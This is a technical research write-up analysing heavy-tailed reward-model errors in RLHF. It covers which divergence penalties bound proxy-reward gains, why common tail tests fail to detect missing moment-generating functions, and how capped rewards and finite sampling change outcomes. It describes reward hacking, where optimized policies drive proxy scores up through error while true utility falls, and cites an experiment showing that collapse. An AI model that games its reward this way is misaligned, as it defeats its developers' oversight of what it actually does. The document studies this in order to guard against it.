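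The author expects errors to have heavier tails than utility in practice, because Goodhart's law is so common and reward hacking often produces extremely high scores. A possible exception is a reward model that is as capable as the policy and constantly updated. Errors will also depend on utility, so the author thinks the outcome depends mainly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are. The author sees little reason to expect an output to be very good when the reward model has overestimated its value by trillions of points.

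## What does finite variance protect against?

A finite variance makes averages over the base policy reliable. The average error of n outputs drawn from the base policy has a standard error of sd(X)/√n, where sd(X) is the standard deviation of the error X. A lognormal error with σ = 1 has a standard deviation of 2.16, so with 10,000 outputs the average is usually within 0.04 of the true mean, 1.65.

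However, training moves the policy away from the base, and these error bars do not apply to the new policy. Finite variance bounds the average error under the new policy only if the ratio of new to old probability is also bounded, and limiting KL divergence constrains that ratio too weakly.

### The chi-squared bound

Write r = q/p for the probability ratio of an output, and let E without a subscript be an average over the base policy. The chi-squared divergence is χ² = E[(r − 1)²], which equals E[r²] − 1. Because r averages 1, the change in the mean error satisfies

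E_q[X] − E[X] = E[(r − 1)(X − E[X])]

≤ √E[(r − 1)²] · √Var(X) = sd(X)·√χ².

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A policy therefore needs a χ² of at least 100/4.67, or about 21, to raise the mean of the standard lognormal error by 10. Kwa and colleagues' construction achieves the same gain at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but its χ² grows without bound as the threshold t rises.

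| Threshold t | KL divergence (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 4,850 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 10³³ |

Finite variance also protects optimization that uses a chi-squared penalty instead of a budget. The gain minus βχ² is at most sd(X)√χ² − βχ², which never exceeds Var(X)/(4β). For the lognormal error and β = 0.1, this bound is 11.7.

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a family of budgets that includes this one. With a chi-squared budget, the policy gives zero probability to outputs with reward U below some threshold t and multiplies the base policy's probability of each other output by a constant times U − t. At small budgets, t can lie below every reward, and then the policy drops nothing. A gain of 10 in the lognormal error requires t = 3.5 and χ² of about 27, and the policy then drops outputs that make up 89% of the base policy's probability.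 Extreme rewards have less influence than under exponential tilting because the weight grows linearly in U instead of like exp(U/β). Zhang and colleagues credit the cutoff with limiting that influence, but the cutoff removes outputs with low rewards.

The bound also covers best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A formula from Zhang and colleagues implies that its χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 100 this limit is 49, so the mean lognormal error can rise by at most 15.2, and it actually rises by about 11.9.

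### Which moment matches which divergence?

Chi-squared limits E[r²] and needs a finite second moment of X. Other divergences average other convex functions f of the ratio, and each needs its own condition on the error. Breuer and Csiszár find that condition from the convex conjugate of f,

f*(y) = the largest value of sy − f(s) over all s ≥ 0.

By this definition, sy ≤ f(s) + f*(y) for every s and y. Setting s = r and y = c + λX, then averaging over the base policy, gives

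c + λE_q[X] ≤ E[f(r)] + E[f*(c + λX)].

If the last term is finite for some c and some positive λ, a limit on the divergence E[f(r)] also limits the mean error. Breuer and Csiszár prove that this condition is also necessary. When it fails, policies can reach any higher mean error, up to the largest possible error, with arbitrarily small divergence.

For KL divergence, f(r) can be written as r log r − r + 1, and its conjugate is exp(y) − 1. The condition is then that E[exp(λX)] is finite for some positive λ. If f grows like r^α with α > 1, the conjugate grows like y^(α/(α−1)), so the condition is that the moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite. The next table applies this to three errors, the last with tail x⁻³.

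| Limited quantity | Condition on X | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | upper limit on X | fails | fails | fails |
| KL(q‖p), or E[r log r] | finite E[exp(λX)] for some λ > 0 | holds | fails | fails |
| E[r^1.1] | finite 11th moment | holds | holds | fails |
| E[r²] | finite variance | holds | holds | holds |

The first row is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It fails to protect even against normal errors, because replacing 1% of a policy's outputs with any others adds at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the divergence.

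A lognormal error meets the condition for every α above 1, but the protection weakens quickly as α approaches 1. Hölder's inequality bounds the new mean by (E[r^α])^(1/α) times the corresponding root of the error's moment of order α/(α − 1). For the standard lognormal, that root is exp(α/(2(α − 1))), which is 2.7 at α = 2, 245 at α = 1.1, and about 10²² at α = 1.01. At α = 1 no bound remains, even though every moment of the error is finite.

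The Pareto mixture described earlier, with its infinite mean and tiny KL divergence, must therefore have infinite χ². One can also check this directly. With probability ε the mixture draws from the density x⁻², so on a lognormal base

E[r²] ≥ ε²√(2π) ∫ exp(y²/2 − 2y) dy, with y = ln x from 0 to infinity,

and the integrand grows without limit.

### Divergences between KL and chi-squared

The same calculation gives infinite χ² for the density 2x⁻³, whose mean is only 2. Kruse and colleagues regard this as a defect of chi-squared and the other power divergences. They show that another lognormal is at finite χ² from a lognormal only if its σ² is less than twice as large, and that power laws never are. A risk analyst with limited data cannot rule out a power law, so a worst case that excludes all of them looks too optimistic. KL divergence has the opposite problem, since it admits alternatives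 with an infinite mean.

Reward maximization doesn't require the trained policy to have power-law errors. But χ² also heavily penalizes rare outputs that are good. A policy that always produces an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a χ² divergence of 999,999.

Kruse and colleagues build divergences between the two extremes. They start from the moment they want to control, say of order m, and look for an f that makes E[f(r)] finite exactly when E_q[X^m] is. Suppose the base density is roughly exp(−Φ(x)) and the new density has a much heavier tail. Far out, log r is then close to Φ(x), so applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to log r recovers x. This suggests

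f(r) = r·[Φ⁻¹(log r)]^m

for large r. For small r they keep r log r, and they choose constants that join the two pieces smoothly. The large-r formula becomes

- r·(log r)^(m/k) for a Weibull error with shape k and unit scale;
- r·exp(mσ√(2 log r)) for a lognormal error.

The table compares the penalties for a policy that produces only errors above x, so r = 1/F̄(x) for each of them. It shows f(r)/r, the penalty per unit of new probability, for a lognormal error with σ = 1, and omits the joining constants.

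| Errors above | KL | Intermediate, m = 1.1 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 278 | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 27 | 3,110 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 5.3 × 10⁶ | 10⁴³ |

The intermediate penalty grows slightly faster than the error, which is enough to prevent a net gain from very large errors. The KL penalty becomes far smaller than the error, while the chi-squared penalty exceeds it by many orders of magnitude.

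Kruse and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean is finite for both lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull errors for every m above 1. The allowed distributions now include power laws with a finite moment of order m, but the worst case stays close to the original family. For a lognormal base, its tail resembles that of a lognormal with σ² multiplied by m²/(m² − 1), which is 4/3 when m = 2.

These divergences have to match the tail of the error. One designed for a lognormal error with parameter σ gives a finite worst case only if the true parameter is below mσ, and one designed for a Weibull error gives no protection against a lognormal error. Kruse and colleagues think some tailoring is unavoidable, but chi-squared needs none here because it requires only finite variance.

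### Zhang and colleagues' theorem

Zhang and colleagues use the shifted-log divergence, with

f(r) = r·(log(r + A))^(1/k),

where A is a constant of at least 1 that keeps the logarithm from going negative. (They write θ for k, so a small θ means a heavy tail, the reverse of Vladimirova and colleagues' convention.) For large r it grows like Kruse and colleagues' Weibull divergence with m = 1.

They then bound it by the Rényi divergence of order α,

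D_α(q‖p) = log E[r^α] / (α − 1), for α > 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α falls to 1, it approaches the KL divergence, provided it is finite for some α above 1.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the proxy reward, after subtracting its base mean, is sub-Weibull with shape k. Precisely, some constant K must satisfy E[exp((|U − E[U]|/K)^k)] ≤ 2. Then for every policy q,

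E_q[U] − E[U] ≤ K·( 2^(1/k)·[D_α(q‖p) + C]^(1/k) + 2 ),

where C depends only on α and k once A is fixed.

Two inequalities lead to this result. For any nonnegative quantity R and a large enough A,

E_q[R] ≤ 2^(1/k)·E[f(r)] + E[exp(R^k)].

With R = |U − E[U]|/K, the last term is at most 2 by assumption. The other inequality, E[f(r)] ≤ [D_α(q‖p) + C]^(1/k), uses the Rényi divergence instead of the shifted-log divergence.

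The bound in Theorem 5.2 is loose when q is close to p. When q equals p, the gain is zero, but for k = 1/2 and α = 2 the bound is still at least 8.9K. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their shifted-log quantity does not vanish for identical distributions. The chi-squared bound does vanish when q equals p, but at large divergences it grows like exp(D₂/2), while the bound in Theorem 5.2 grows only like a power of D_α.

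Lognormal rewards fall outside the theorem, since no k above zero satisfies its assumption. A Rényi budget limits them anyway. Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so a budget D at order 2 also applies at every order between 1 and 2, and Hölder's inequality holds at each of them. Writing n for the matching moment order, the new mean of a standard lognormal is at most exp(D/n + n/2) for every n ≥ 2. If D is at least 2, the best choice is n = √(2D), which gives

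E_q[X] ≤ exp(√(2D)).

With a budget of 10 nats, the mean error cannot exceed about 88.

A Rényi penalty is less safe than a Rényi budget. For the policy that draws only outputs with reward above m, the ratio r is constant on those outputs, so the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence for every α. The earlier argument against a KL penalty therefore also applies here, and the score under a Rényi penalty has no upper limit for any heavy-tailed reward. Kruse and colleagues treat Rényi and power divergences as equivalent, which is correct for budgets because one is an increasing function of the other. As a penalty, however, the Rényi divergence is weaker because of its logarithm. Theorem 5.2 concerns budgets, while Zhang and colleagues' experiments use the penalty.

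### A bounded proxy gain can still be all error

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues rules out an arbitrarily high proxy reward within a fixed budget. They say that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model, but true utility does not appear in the theorem, so the bounded gain could consist entirely of error.

Suppose true utility V is standard normal and the error X is an independent lognormal with σ = 1, so the proxy is U = V + X. At very small chi-squared budgets, the best policy's weight is almost linear in U, so the means of V and X rise nearly in proportion to their variances, 1 and 4.67. True utility therefore accounts for about 1/(1 + 4.67), or 18%, of the proxy gain.

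At larger budgets the threshold t matters. Integrating by parts, as in the earlier selection formula, shows that the average utility under this policy is exactly

E_q[V] = 1 / E[U − t | U > t].

The denominator is the average amount by which a reward above t exceeds t. With a lognormal error, this excess eventually grows without limit as t rises, so the gain in utility disappears.

| χ² | Gain in proxy reward | Average of V |
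|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 22 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 million | 159 | 0.04 |

The average of V peaks at about 0.53, near χ² = 4. Most of that improvement disappears at larger budgets, even though the proxy gain stays finite. If V and X depend on each other, utility can also fall below its starting value. The chi-squared inequality applies to V too, so the fall is at most sd(V)·√χ².

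## Why do the usual checks miss these errors?

To check the tail of a reward, a developer can draw n outputs from the base policy, score them, and examine the scores. The empirical distribution of those scores has finitely many values, so all its moments and its MGF are finite. Any conclusion about the population's MGF therefore requires extrapolating beyond the largest score. The standard checks extrapolate in different ways, and several do not test whether the MGF is finite. As before, we treat the reward as pure error.

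### Sample variance and kurtosis

With 10,000 draws of a lognormal error with σ = 1, the sample variance usually lands within 10 or 20% of the true 4.67, so nothing looks wrong. Kurtosis is more sensitive to extreme values, but the kurtosis of n observations can never exceed n, whatever the population. A sample of 100 therefore cannot reach the lognormal's true value of 113.9.

Knowing the kurtosis exactly wouldn't help either. The table compares the almost normal lognormal from earlier with two gamma errors. A gamma error with shape a has density proportional to x^(a−1)exp(−x), and its MGF is finite for every λ below 1.

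| Error | Skewness | Kurtosis | MGF finite for some λ > 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.16 | no |
| Gamma, a = 44 | 0.30 | 3.14 | yes |
| Gamma, a = 0.2 | 4.5 | 33 | yes |

With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.05, twice the gap between the first two rows, so sample kurtosis can't reliably distinguish them. A large kurtosis also doesn't imply that the MGF is missing, since the error with by far the largest kurtosis has one.

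### Tests for infinite moments

Econometricians have formal tests of whether a moment is finite. *Testing for (In)Finite Moments* (Trapani, 2016) takes an infinite kth moment as the null hypothesis, under which the sample moment m grows without limit as data accumulate. The test rescales m to remove its units, draws r artificial standard normal numbers, multiplies each by √exp(m), and counts how many products fall below a fixed number such as 1. If m is very large, the products are so spread out that almost exactly half fall below 1. If m has settled at a moderate value, clearly more than half do, and the test rejects the null hypothesis.

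For the standard lognormal, the rescaled second moment is 1.73, so about 66% of the products fall below 1. With r = 1,000 artificial numbers, that share is ten standard errors above one half, and the test correctly rejects an infinite variance. The rescaled fourth moment is 18.2, so the expected excess over one half is only 0.00004. Rejecting an infinite fourth moment would take about 500 million artificial numbers, so in practice the test could fail to reject it even though the fourth moment is finite.

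Fedotenkov (2014), in *A note on the bootstrap method*, discusses a test with the opposite null hypothesis, that the moment is finite. The test compares the moment in the full sample with that in a subsample, since the two grow at different rates when the true moment is infinite. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) instead uses the largest observations and reduces the problem to one unknown parameter, the tail index.

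When these tests work, they correctly show that the moment being tested is finite for lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with k below 1. But a finite moment does not imply a finite MGF.

One possible fix is to test Y = exp(λX) instead of X, because the mean of Y is the MGF of X at λ. This works in principle for exponential X, since Y then has a power-law tail, y^(−1/λ), as Trapani's theory assumes. For lognormal X, the tail of Y eventually falls more slowly than any power of y, which the theory doesn't cover. When λ is small, a realistic sample of Y also shows no sign of the problem.

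### The sample MGF

The direct estimate of the MGF is the average of exp(λX) over the sample. For a standard lognormal error with λ = 0.01 (β = 100) and 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 1.0169 with a standard error of about 0.0002, although the true value is infinite. The estimate moves noticeably only if the sample of n draws contains an error x large enough that exp(λx)/n is not small, which takes roughly 10¹⁶ draws.

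At larger λ the estimate is unstable for heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors alike. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) explain in *Convergence of large deviation estimators* that the largest observation comes to dominate the sum as λ grows. The logarithm of the sample MGF is then about λ·X_max − ln n, which is linear in λ with the sample maximum as its slope.

With β = 0.1 (so λ = 10) and 10,000 draws, the estimated best score, β times the logarithm of the sample MGF at λ, is about X_max − 0.9, where X_max is the largest error drawn. For lognormal errors, this estimate is usually between 30 and 81. For standard normal errors it is about 2.9, while the correct value is 5. Both estimates are far too low, and a single draw determines most of each. Since this happens even for normal errors, which have an MGF, it does not show that the MGF is missing.

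For normal errors, Rohwer and colleagues put the limit of the reliable range at roughly λ = √(ln n), which is about 3 for 10,000 draws. Ordinary error bars are valid only up to half that limit. The range widens very slowly with more data.

They also simulated exponential errors with mean 1, using 1,000 draws and 200 repetitions. The estimates were accurate up to λ = 1/2, and their errors increased sharply between 1/2 and 1. Beyond 1, the estimates were still finite even though the true MGF is infinite. For power laws, Rohwer and colleagues note that the estimate diverges at every nonzero λ as the sample grows. By the law of large numbers, the estimate for lognormal errors also diverges at every positive λ, though at λ = 0.01 the divergence would only show up in samples too large to collect in practice.

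### The Hill estimator and the extreme-value index

Extreme-value theory classifies tails by how the maximum of a large sample behaves after suitable shifting and rescaling. The possible limits are indexed by one parameter, the extreme-value index γ. A positive γ means the tail falls roughly like x^(−1/γ), and a negative γ means the errors have a finite upper limit. The case γ = 0, called the Gumbel class, contains normal, exponential and lognormal errors, and Weibull errors of every shape. Some of these errors have an MGF and others don't, so finding γ = 0 does not establish whether the MGF exists.

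The Hill estimator is the most widely used estimate of γ. Sort the observations from largest to smallest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, choose a number m, and compute

γ̂ = (1/m) Σ ln(X_i / X_(m+1)), with i running from 1 to m.

*On the Generalized Hill Process for Small Parameters and Applications* (2011) says that Hill introduced his estimator for the Pareto distribution, an exact power law. *On Asymptotic Properties of the Separating Hill Estimator* (2015) restricts the estimator to γ > 0, where the tail follows a power law up to a slowly varying factor. Analysts plot γ̂ against m and look for a flat stretch. Trapani warns that the estimate converges slowly and that a bad choice of m can ruin it.

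The next table gives roughly what the estimator returns, on average, for 10,000 observations.

| Error | m = 1,000 | m = 100 | m = 10 | Limit γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Power law, tail x⁻³ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

At m = 100 the lognormal and the power law are indistinguishable, so the Hill estimate can suggest an infinite third moment when every moment is finite. Over a wider range of m, the estimate for lognormal errors drifts downward, as it does for normal errors. A Hill plot that doesn't settle is evidence against a power law but not evidence that the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues interpret an unstable Hill plot of reward-model scores as showing no evidence of a heavy tail, but lognormal errors also produce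 drifting Hill plots and are heavy-tailed by their own definition.

The estimator also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward changes all the ratios in the formula but does not affect whether the MGF exists.

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the rewards above a threshold avoids this dependence on the zero point. Its shape parameter ξ estimates the same index γ, and ξ = 0 is the exponential case. The fit is more informative at a finite threshold than in the limit. Around the top 1% of the distribution, the locally best ξ is about −0.13 for normal errors, 0 for exponential, 0.22 for Weibull with k = 1/2, and 0.25 for the standard lognormal. In a sample of 10,000, the top 1% is 100 observations and the standard error is about 0.12, so the fit gives only weak evidence that ξ is positive. With more data one would normally raise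 the threshold, which shrinks both positive values toward zero. A fitted ξ close to zero is therefore compatible with a missing MGF.

The vocabulary makes these results easy to misread. Gardes and Girard (2011), in *Estimation of the Weibull tail-coefficient with linear combination of upper order statistics*, describe the whole Gumbel class as "light tailed", so a lognormal error counts as light-tailed in their usage.

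### Checks aimed at the exponential boundary

The boundary that matters for the MGF is the exponential distribution, and some checks compare a sample with it directly. The mean excess is the average amount by which errors above u exceed u:

e(u) = E[X − u | X > u] = (1/F̄(u)) ∫ F̄(x) dx, with x running from u to infinity.

When the hazard rate h′ changes slowly, e(u) is close to 1/h′(u). This gives the growth rates

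- σ²u/ln u for a lognormal error with μ = 0;
- u^(1−k)/k for a Weibull error;
- a constant for an exponential error;
- 1/u for a standard normal error.

*Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) interprets a rising curve in a mean excess plot as a heavy tail and a falling curve as a light tail. It calls the exponential distribution, whose curve is flat, "medium-tailed".

If the mean excess e(u) eventually stays below some constant smaller than the penalty strength β, then E[exp(X/β)] is finite. If it eventually stays above some constant larger than β, the expectation is infinite. The proof uses G(u), the integral of F̄ from u to infinity, which satisfies e(u) = G(u)/F̄(u) and G′(u) = −G(u)/e(u). When e(u) stays below c, G falls at least as fast as exp(−u/c), and when e(u) stays above c, G falls no faster than that. The Hill estimator applied to Y = exp(X/β) measures the same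 quantity, because each log ratio is a difference of errors divided by β, which makes γ̂ the sample mean excess divided by β. An estimate above 1, the value at which a power law loses its mean, therefore corresponds to a mean excess above β.

The table shows the mean excess for 10,000 observations, with approximate standard errors. Each entry is in units of the error's standard deviation, so you can compare it with β after rescaling the reward to variance 1.

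| Error | Above the top 10% | Above the top 1% | Above the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.47 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.12 |
| Exponential | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.32 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 3.5 ± 1.3 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.30 ± 0.06 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 3.8 ± 1.5 |

For the last two errors, the rise from the first column to the second is much larger than the noise, so the check succeeds. With 1,000 observations, the standard lognormal's values would be 1.3 ± 0.2 and 2.3 ± 1.0, which could easily come from a flat curve, and the 0.1% column would be computed from a single observation.

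A rising mean excess plot does not identify the distribution. According to *When does the mean excess plot look linear?* (2010), only generalized Pareto distributions have an exactly linear mean excess. The standard lognormal comes close, with a slope that falls only from 0.33 to 0.27 across the thresholds in the table. An analyst could easily mistake the lognormal's tail for a power law, but the mistake is harmless here because neither has an MGF.

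An exponential Q–Q plot gives similar information. It plots the ith largest observation against ln(n/i), which is roughly the value expected at that rank in a standard exponential sample. The slope is about 1/h′. Exponential errors give a straight line, normal errors give a curve that flattens, and lognormal errors give a curve that keeps getting steeper. Plotting the logarithm of the observed tail against x swaps the axes, so the lognormal curve flattens as it falls. A normal Q–Q plot is less useful because it bends upward for both lognormal and exponential errors, even though exponential errors have an MGF.

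All these plots are noisiest at the right-hand end, which is the part needed to judge the tail. *Weak limits for exploratory plots in the analysis of extremes* (Das and Ghosh, 2010) derives confidence bounds for Q–Q and mean excess plots, but only for power-law tails, so the bounds do not cover lognormal or Weibull errors.

Gardes and Girard designed their method for the Weibull case. They assume that the inverse of the cumulative hazard h is t^θ times a slowly varying factor. Like the sub-Weibull parameter, θ is 1/k for Weibull errors, and there is no MGF when θ exceeds 1. One of their estimators, due to Beirlant and colleagues, amounts to dividing a Hill estimate by the value that exponential errors would give. In the Hill table, this gives 2 in every column for the Weibull, up to rounding. For the standard lognormal, the estimate rises from about 1.5 to 1.9 to 2.2, and it would keep rising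 because no finite θ fits a lognormal.

With m = 100, the standard error is θ/10, which is small enough to distinguish θ = 1.9 from θ = 1. The estimator cannot distinguish exponential errors from errors with the tail exp(−x/ln x), because θ = 1 for both.

Iwashita and Klar (2023), in *A gamma tail statistic and its asymptotics*, study a check based on the single big jump. For two independent positive errors, the check averages the ratio |X₁ − X₂|/(X₁ + X₂) over pairs whose sum exceeds d. A ratio near 1 means that one error supplies almost the whole sum. As d grows, the average tends to 1 for lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with shape k below 1. It equals 1/2 at every d for exponential errors, and never exceeds 1/2 when the logarithm of the density is concave, as with half-normal errors. Iwashita and Klar estimate the average from all pairs in the sample. An older method that used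 each observation in only one pair was at most 40% as efficient for exponential errors.

### Missed tails and false alarms

All the boundary checks fail for the lognormal with σ = 0.1. Its mean excess falls as the threshold rises, as it does for a normal error, because the hazard rate of a lognormal rises before it falls. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0, the hazard rate peaks at x = 2.66, and the chance of an error that large is about 6 × 10⁻²³. Below that point the hazard rate rises as it would for a light tail, so a sample of 10,000, or even 10 billion, will correctly show a light tail over the whole observed range. With σ = 0.25, about 0.02% of errors lie beyond the peak, so 10,000 draws contain about two of them. With σ = 1, the hazard rate falls through most of the distribution, which is why the checks work there.

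The checks can also raise false alarms. The gamma error with shape 0.2 has a falling hazard rate, and its mean excess rises from 0.2 at u = 0 toward a limit of 1. Over a limited range, this looks like the rise of a heavy-tailed error, although the MGF exists for every λ below 1. Iwashita and Klar's statistic equals 0.80 for this error at every d, so an analyst has to check whether the statistic keeps rising with d as well as whether it exceeds 1/2. Even a rise to 1 does not prove that the error is heavy-tailed, because single-big-jump behavior can also occur outside the heavy-tailed class, as *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows.

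### Why no sample can settle the question

A better statistic would not remove the problem. Suppose a test uses n rewards and, for every light-tailed error, wrongly reports a missing MGF at most 5% of the time. Any heavy-tailed error can be capped at a level it exceeds with probability at most δ/n. The capped error has an MGF for every λ, so the test reports a missing MGF for it at most 5% of the time. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of n from the original error contains no value above the cap, so capping leaves the sample unchanged. The test therefore detects the heavy tail with probability at most 5% + δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the detection probability is at most 5%, which is no higher than the allowed false alarm rate.

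For the standard lognormal, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the cap is at 116.

The argument also works in the other direction. An error that is lognormal once in a million outputs and normal otherwise has no MGF, yet 99% of samples of 10,000 outputs contain only normal errors. A test that usually classifies the normal error as safe will therefore usually classify this mixture as safe too.

Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, prove a related result for errors already known to be sub-Gaussian. The sub-Gaussian parameter of an error X with mean zero is the smallest ξ² for which E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²ξ²/2) at every λ. No estimator of this parameter is uniformly consistent, even when the parameter has a known upper bound, so the worst-case estimation error over all such distributions does not go to zero as the sample size n grows. Their proof compares two distributions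 that have different parameters but cannot be reliably told apart from a sample of size n.

Restricting the error to values between −1 and 1 makes the worst-case error shrink to zero, but only at the rate 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of observations. Increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million reduces the worst-case error by less than a third.

For any fixed error distribution, Liu and colleagues' estimator converges if the error is sub-Gaussian and diverges if it is not. That guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data, so it gives no sample size at which a developer could declare the tail safe. The estimator also can't separate errors that have an MGF from those that don't, because it diverges for exponential errors, which have an MGF but are not sub-Gaussian.

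Useful conclusions therefore need an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail. If the whole tail is Weibull, a few hundred large observations are enough to distinguish k = 1/2 from k = 1. Kruse and colleagues caution that limited data often cannot separate lognormal, Weibull and power-law tails, but the existence of the MGF does not depend on which of these is correct. We still have to assume that the observed pattern continues beyond the data, which matters for the MGF and which the data cannot test.

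## Does the result matter when rewards are capped and samples are finite?

One objection to the result is that real rewards are bounded, so the tilted policy always exists. Kwa and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They call a bounded reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over its range. Learning theory often assumes bounded rewards. For example, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best KL-regularized objective grows only like 1/ε, but it treats the scale of the reward as a constant.

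The optimum for a bounded reward can still be a bad one, depending on how high the cap is compared with β.

### How high is too high?

Replace every reward above m by m. The outputs at the cap have total base probability F̄(m), and tilting gives each of them the weight exp(λm), so they contribute

exp(λm)·F̄(m)

to the normalizer. This exceeds 1 once λm is greater than −log F̄(m), the quantity we have called h(m). When β is large compared with typical errors, ordinary outputs contribute only a little more than 1. Beyond this crossover, the outputs near the cap therefore take over the policy.

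With β = 10, or λ = 0.1, the crossover for a standard lognormal error is near m = 150, a level the base policy exceeds about once in 4 million outputs. The contribution rises abruptly, from 0.045 with a cap of 100 to 28 with a cap of 200. For a Weibull error with k = 1/2, the crossover is at m = 100, which the base policy exceeds once in 22,000 outputs. The table shows the best policy for this Weibull error at β = 10.

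| Cap m | Base chance of exceeding m | exp(λm)·F̄(m) | Outputs at the cap | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.08 | 6% | 5 |
| 49 | 0.09% | 0.12 | 8% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 1 | 28% | 56 |
| 225 | 0.00003% | 1,808 | 65% | 219 |

We can also work out what happens to true utility. Let V be standard normal and independent of the error. The weight exp(λ·min(U, m)) has slope λ times itself below the cap and slope 0 above it, so integrating by parts, as in the selection formula, gives

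E_q[V] = λ · (probability under q that U is below m).

Without errors or a cap, V would average λ = 0.1. The policy loses a fraction of this gain equal to the fraction of its outputs at the cap. The average of V is about 0.094 with a cap of 25 and about 0.035 with a cap of 225, and it tends to 0 as the cap rises. An optimal policy still exists, but past the crossover most of its outputs are at the cap because of reward errors.

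For a Weibull error with any k below 1, the crossover is at m = β^(1/(1−k)), and the base policy exceeds it with probability exp(−β^(k/(1−k))). At k = 0.9 and β = 10, the crossover is at a reward of 10¹⁰, and the probability of exceeding it is exp(−10⁹). This error has no MGF, but it can be harmless in practice. It behaves like an exponential error, which causes trouble only when β is 1 or less. With k still at 0.9, the base policy exceeds the crossover about once in 40,000 outputs at β = 1.3, and with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at β = 1.5.

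A larger β therefore helps when the reward is capped, although it cannot help when the reward is unbounded. For the lognormal error, raising β from 10 to 100 moves the crossover to about 3,700, a value the error exceeds with probability about 10⁻¹⁶ under the base policy.

However, β = 10 is a strong penalty, equal to 4.6 standard deviations of the lognormal error. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 standard deviations for news summaries. At that setting, exp(λm)·F̄(m) exceeds 1 for every cap, and most of the best policy's outputs are at the cap, however high it is. With normal errors and the same β, the average reward settles at 10 standard deviations, so a cap well above that has almost no effect.

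### What can sampling reach?

A finite sample works much like a cap, because rewards that are never sampled cannot affect training. The largest of n draws is usually near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. More precisely, Rohwer and colleagues show that if a single draw exceeds some level with probability τ/n, then all n draws stay below that level with probability about exp(−τ).

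The largest of a million standard lognormal draws is typically about 116. For a billion draws it is about 400, and for a trillion about 1,100. With 99% probability, all of a billion draws are below about 820. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of n Weibull errors with k below 1 grows like (ln n)^(1/k). For k = 1/2 and a billion draws, (ln n)^(1/k) is about 430.

Training also needs enough such outputs to learn from. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that estimating averages under a new distribution by reweighting draws from an old one takes roughly exp(KL) draws, provided the log ratio of the two probabilities stays close to its average. With far fewer draws, the sample will probably miss the outputs that carry most of the new distribution's probability. The policy with a cap of 225 in the table has a KL divergence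 of 14.0 nats from the base, so it requires about 1.2 million draws. That is close to the 3.3 million draws the base policy needs on average to produce one output above the cap.

A few million samples can therefore reach the crossover for both errors at β = 10, but they cannot reach the extreme policies that raise the average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. With a threshold of 1,000,000, those policies rely on lognormal errors that the base policy produces with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. Nobody will draw such an error from the base policy, so the proof that these policies exist is a poor guide to what ordinary sampling would find.

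But training samples from the current policy, which has already moved from the base policy toward higher rewards. An ideal learner could draw 1,000 outputs per round, then switch to producing only outputs that score above the best one so far, in the same proportions as the base policy. Each round would cut the base policy's total probability of producing one of the learner's remaining outputs by a factor of about 1,000. The learner would pass a lognormal error of 1,000,000 after about 15 rounds, or 15,000 outputs in total.

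No real learner can do this perfectly. It would have to learn from a few outputs with large errors how to produce outputs with even larger ones. That is plausible if the error grows with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of uses of "the" in the Pythia experiment, where training did reach extreme rewards. If the error instead occurs only on one strange string with nothing similar around it, the learner has to find that string by luck.

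Zhang and colleagues tested finite training with a deliberately heavy-tailed reward. They standardized the scores of a small reward model and replaced each score r by |r|^κ with its original sign, for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. This keeps the order of the outputs but stretches the extremes. At κ = 8, for example, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model, held out of training, as a stand-in for true utility. With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the stronger reward model's scores rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

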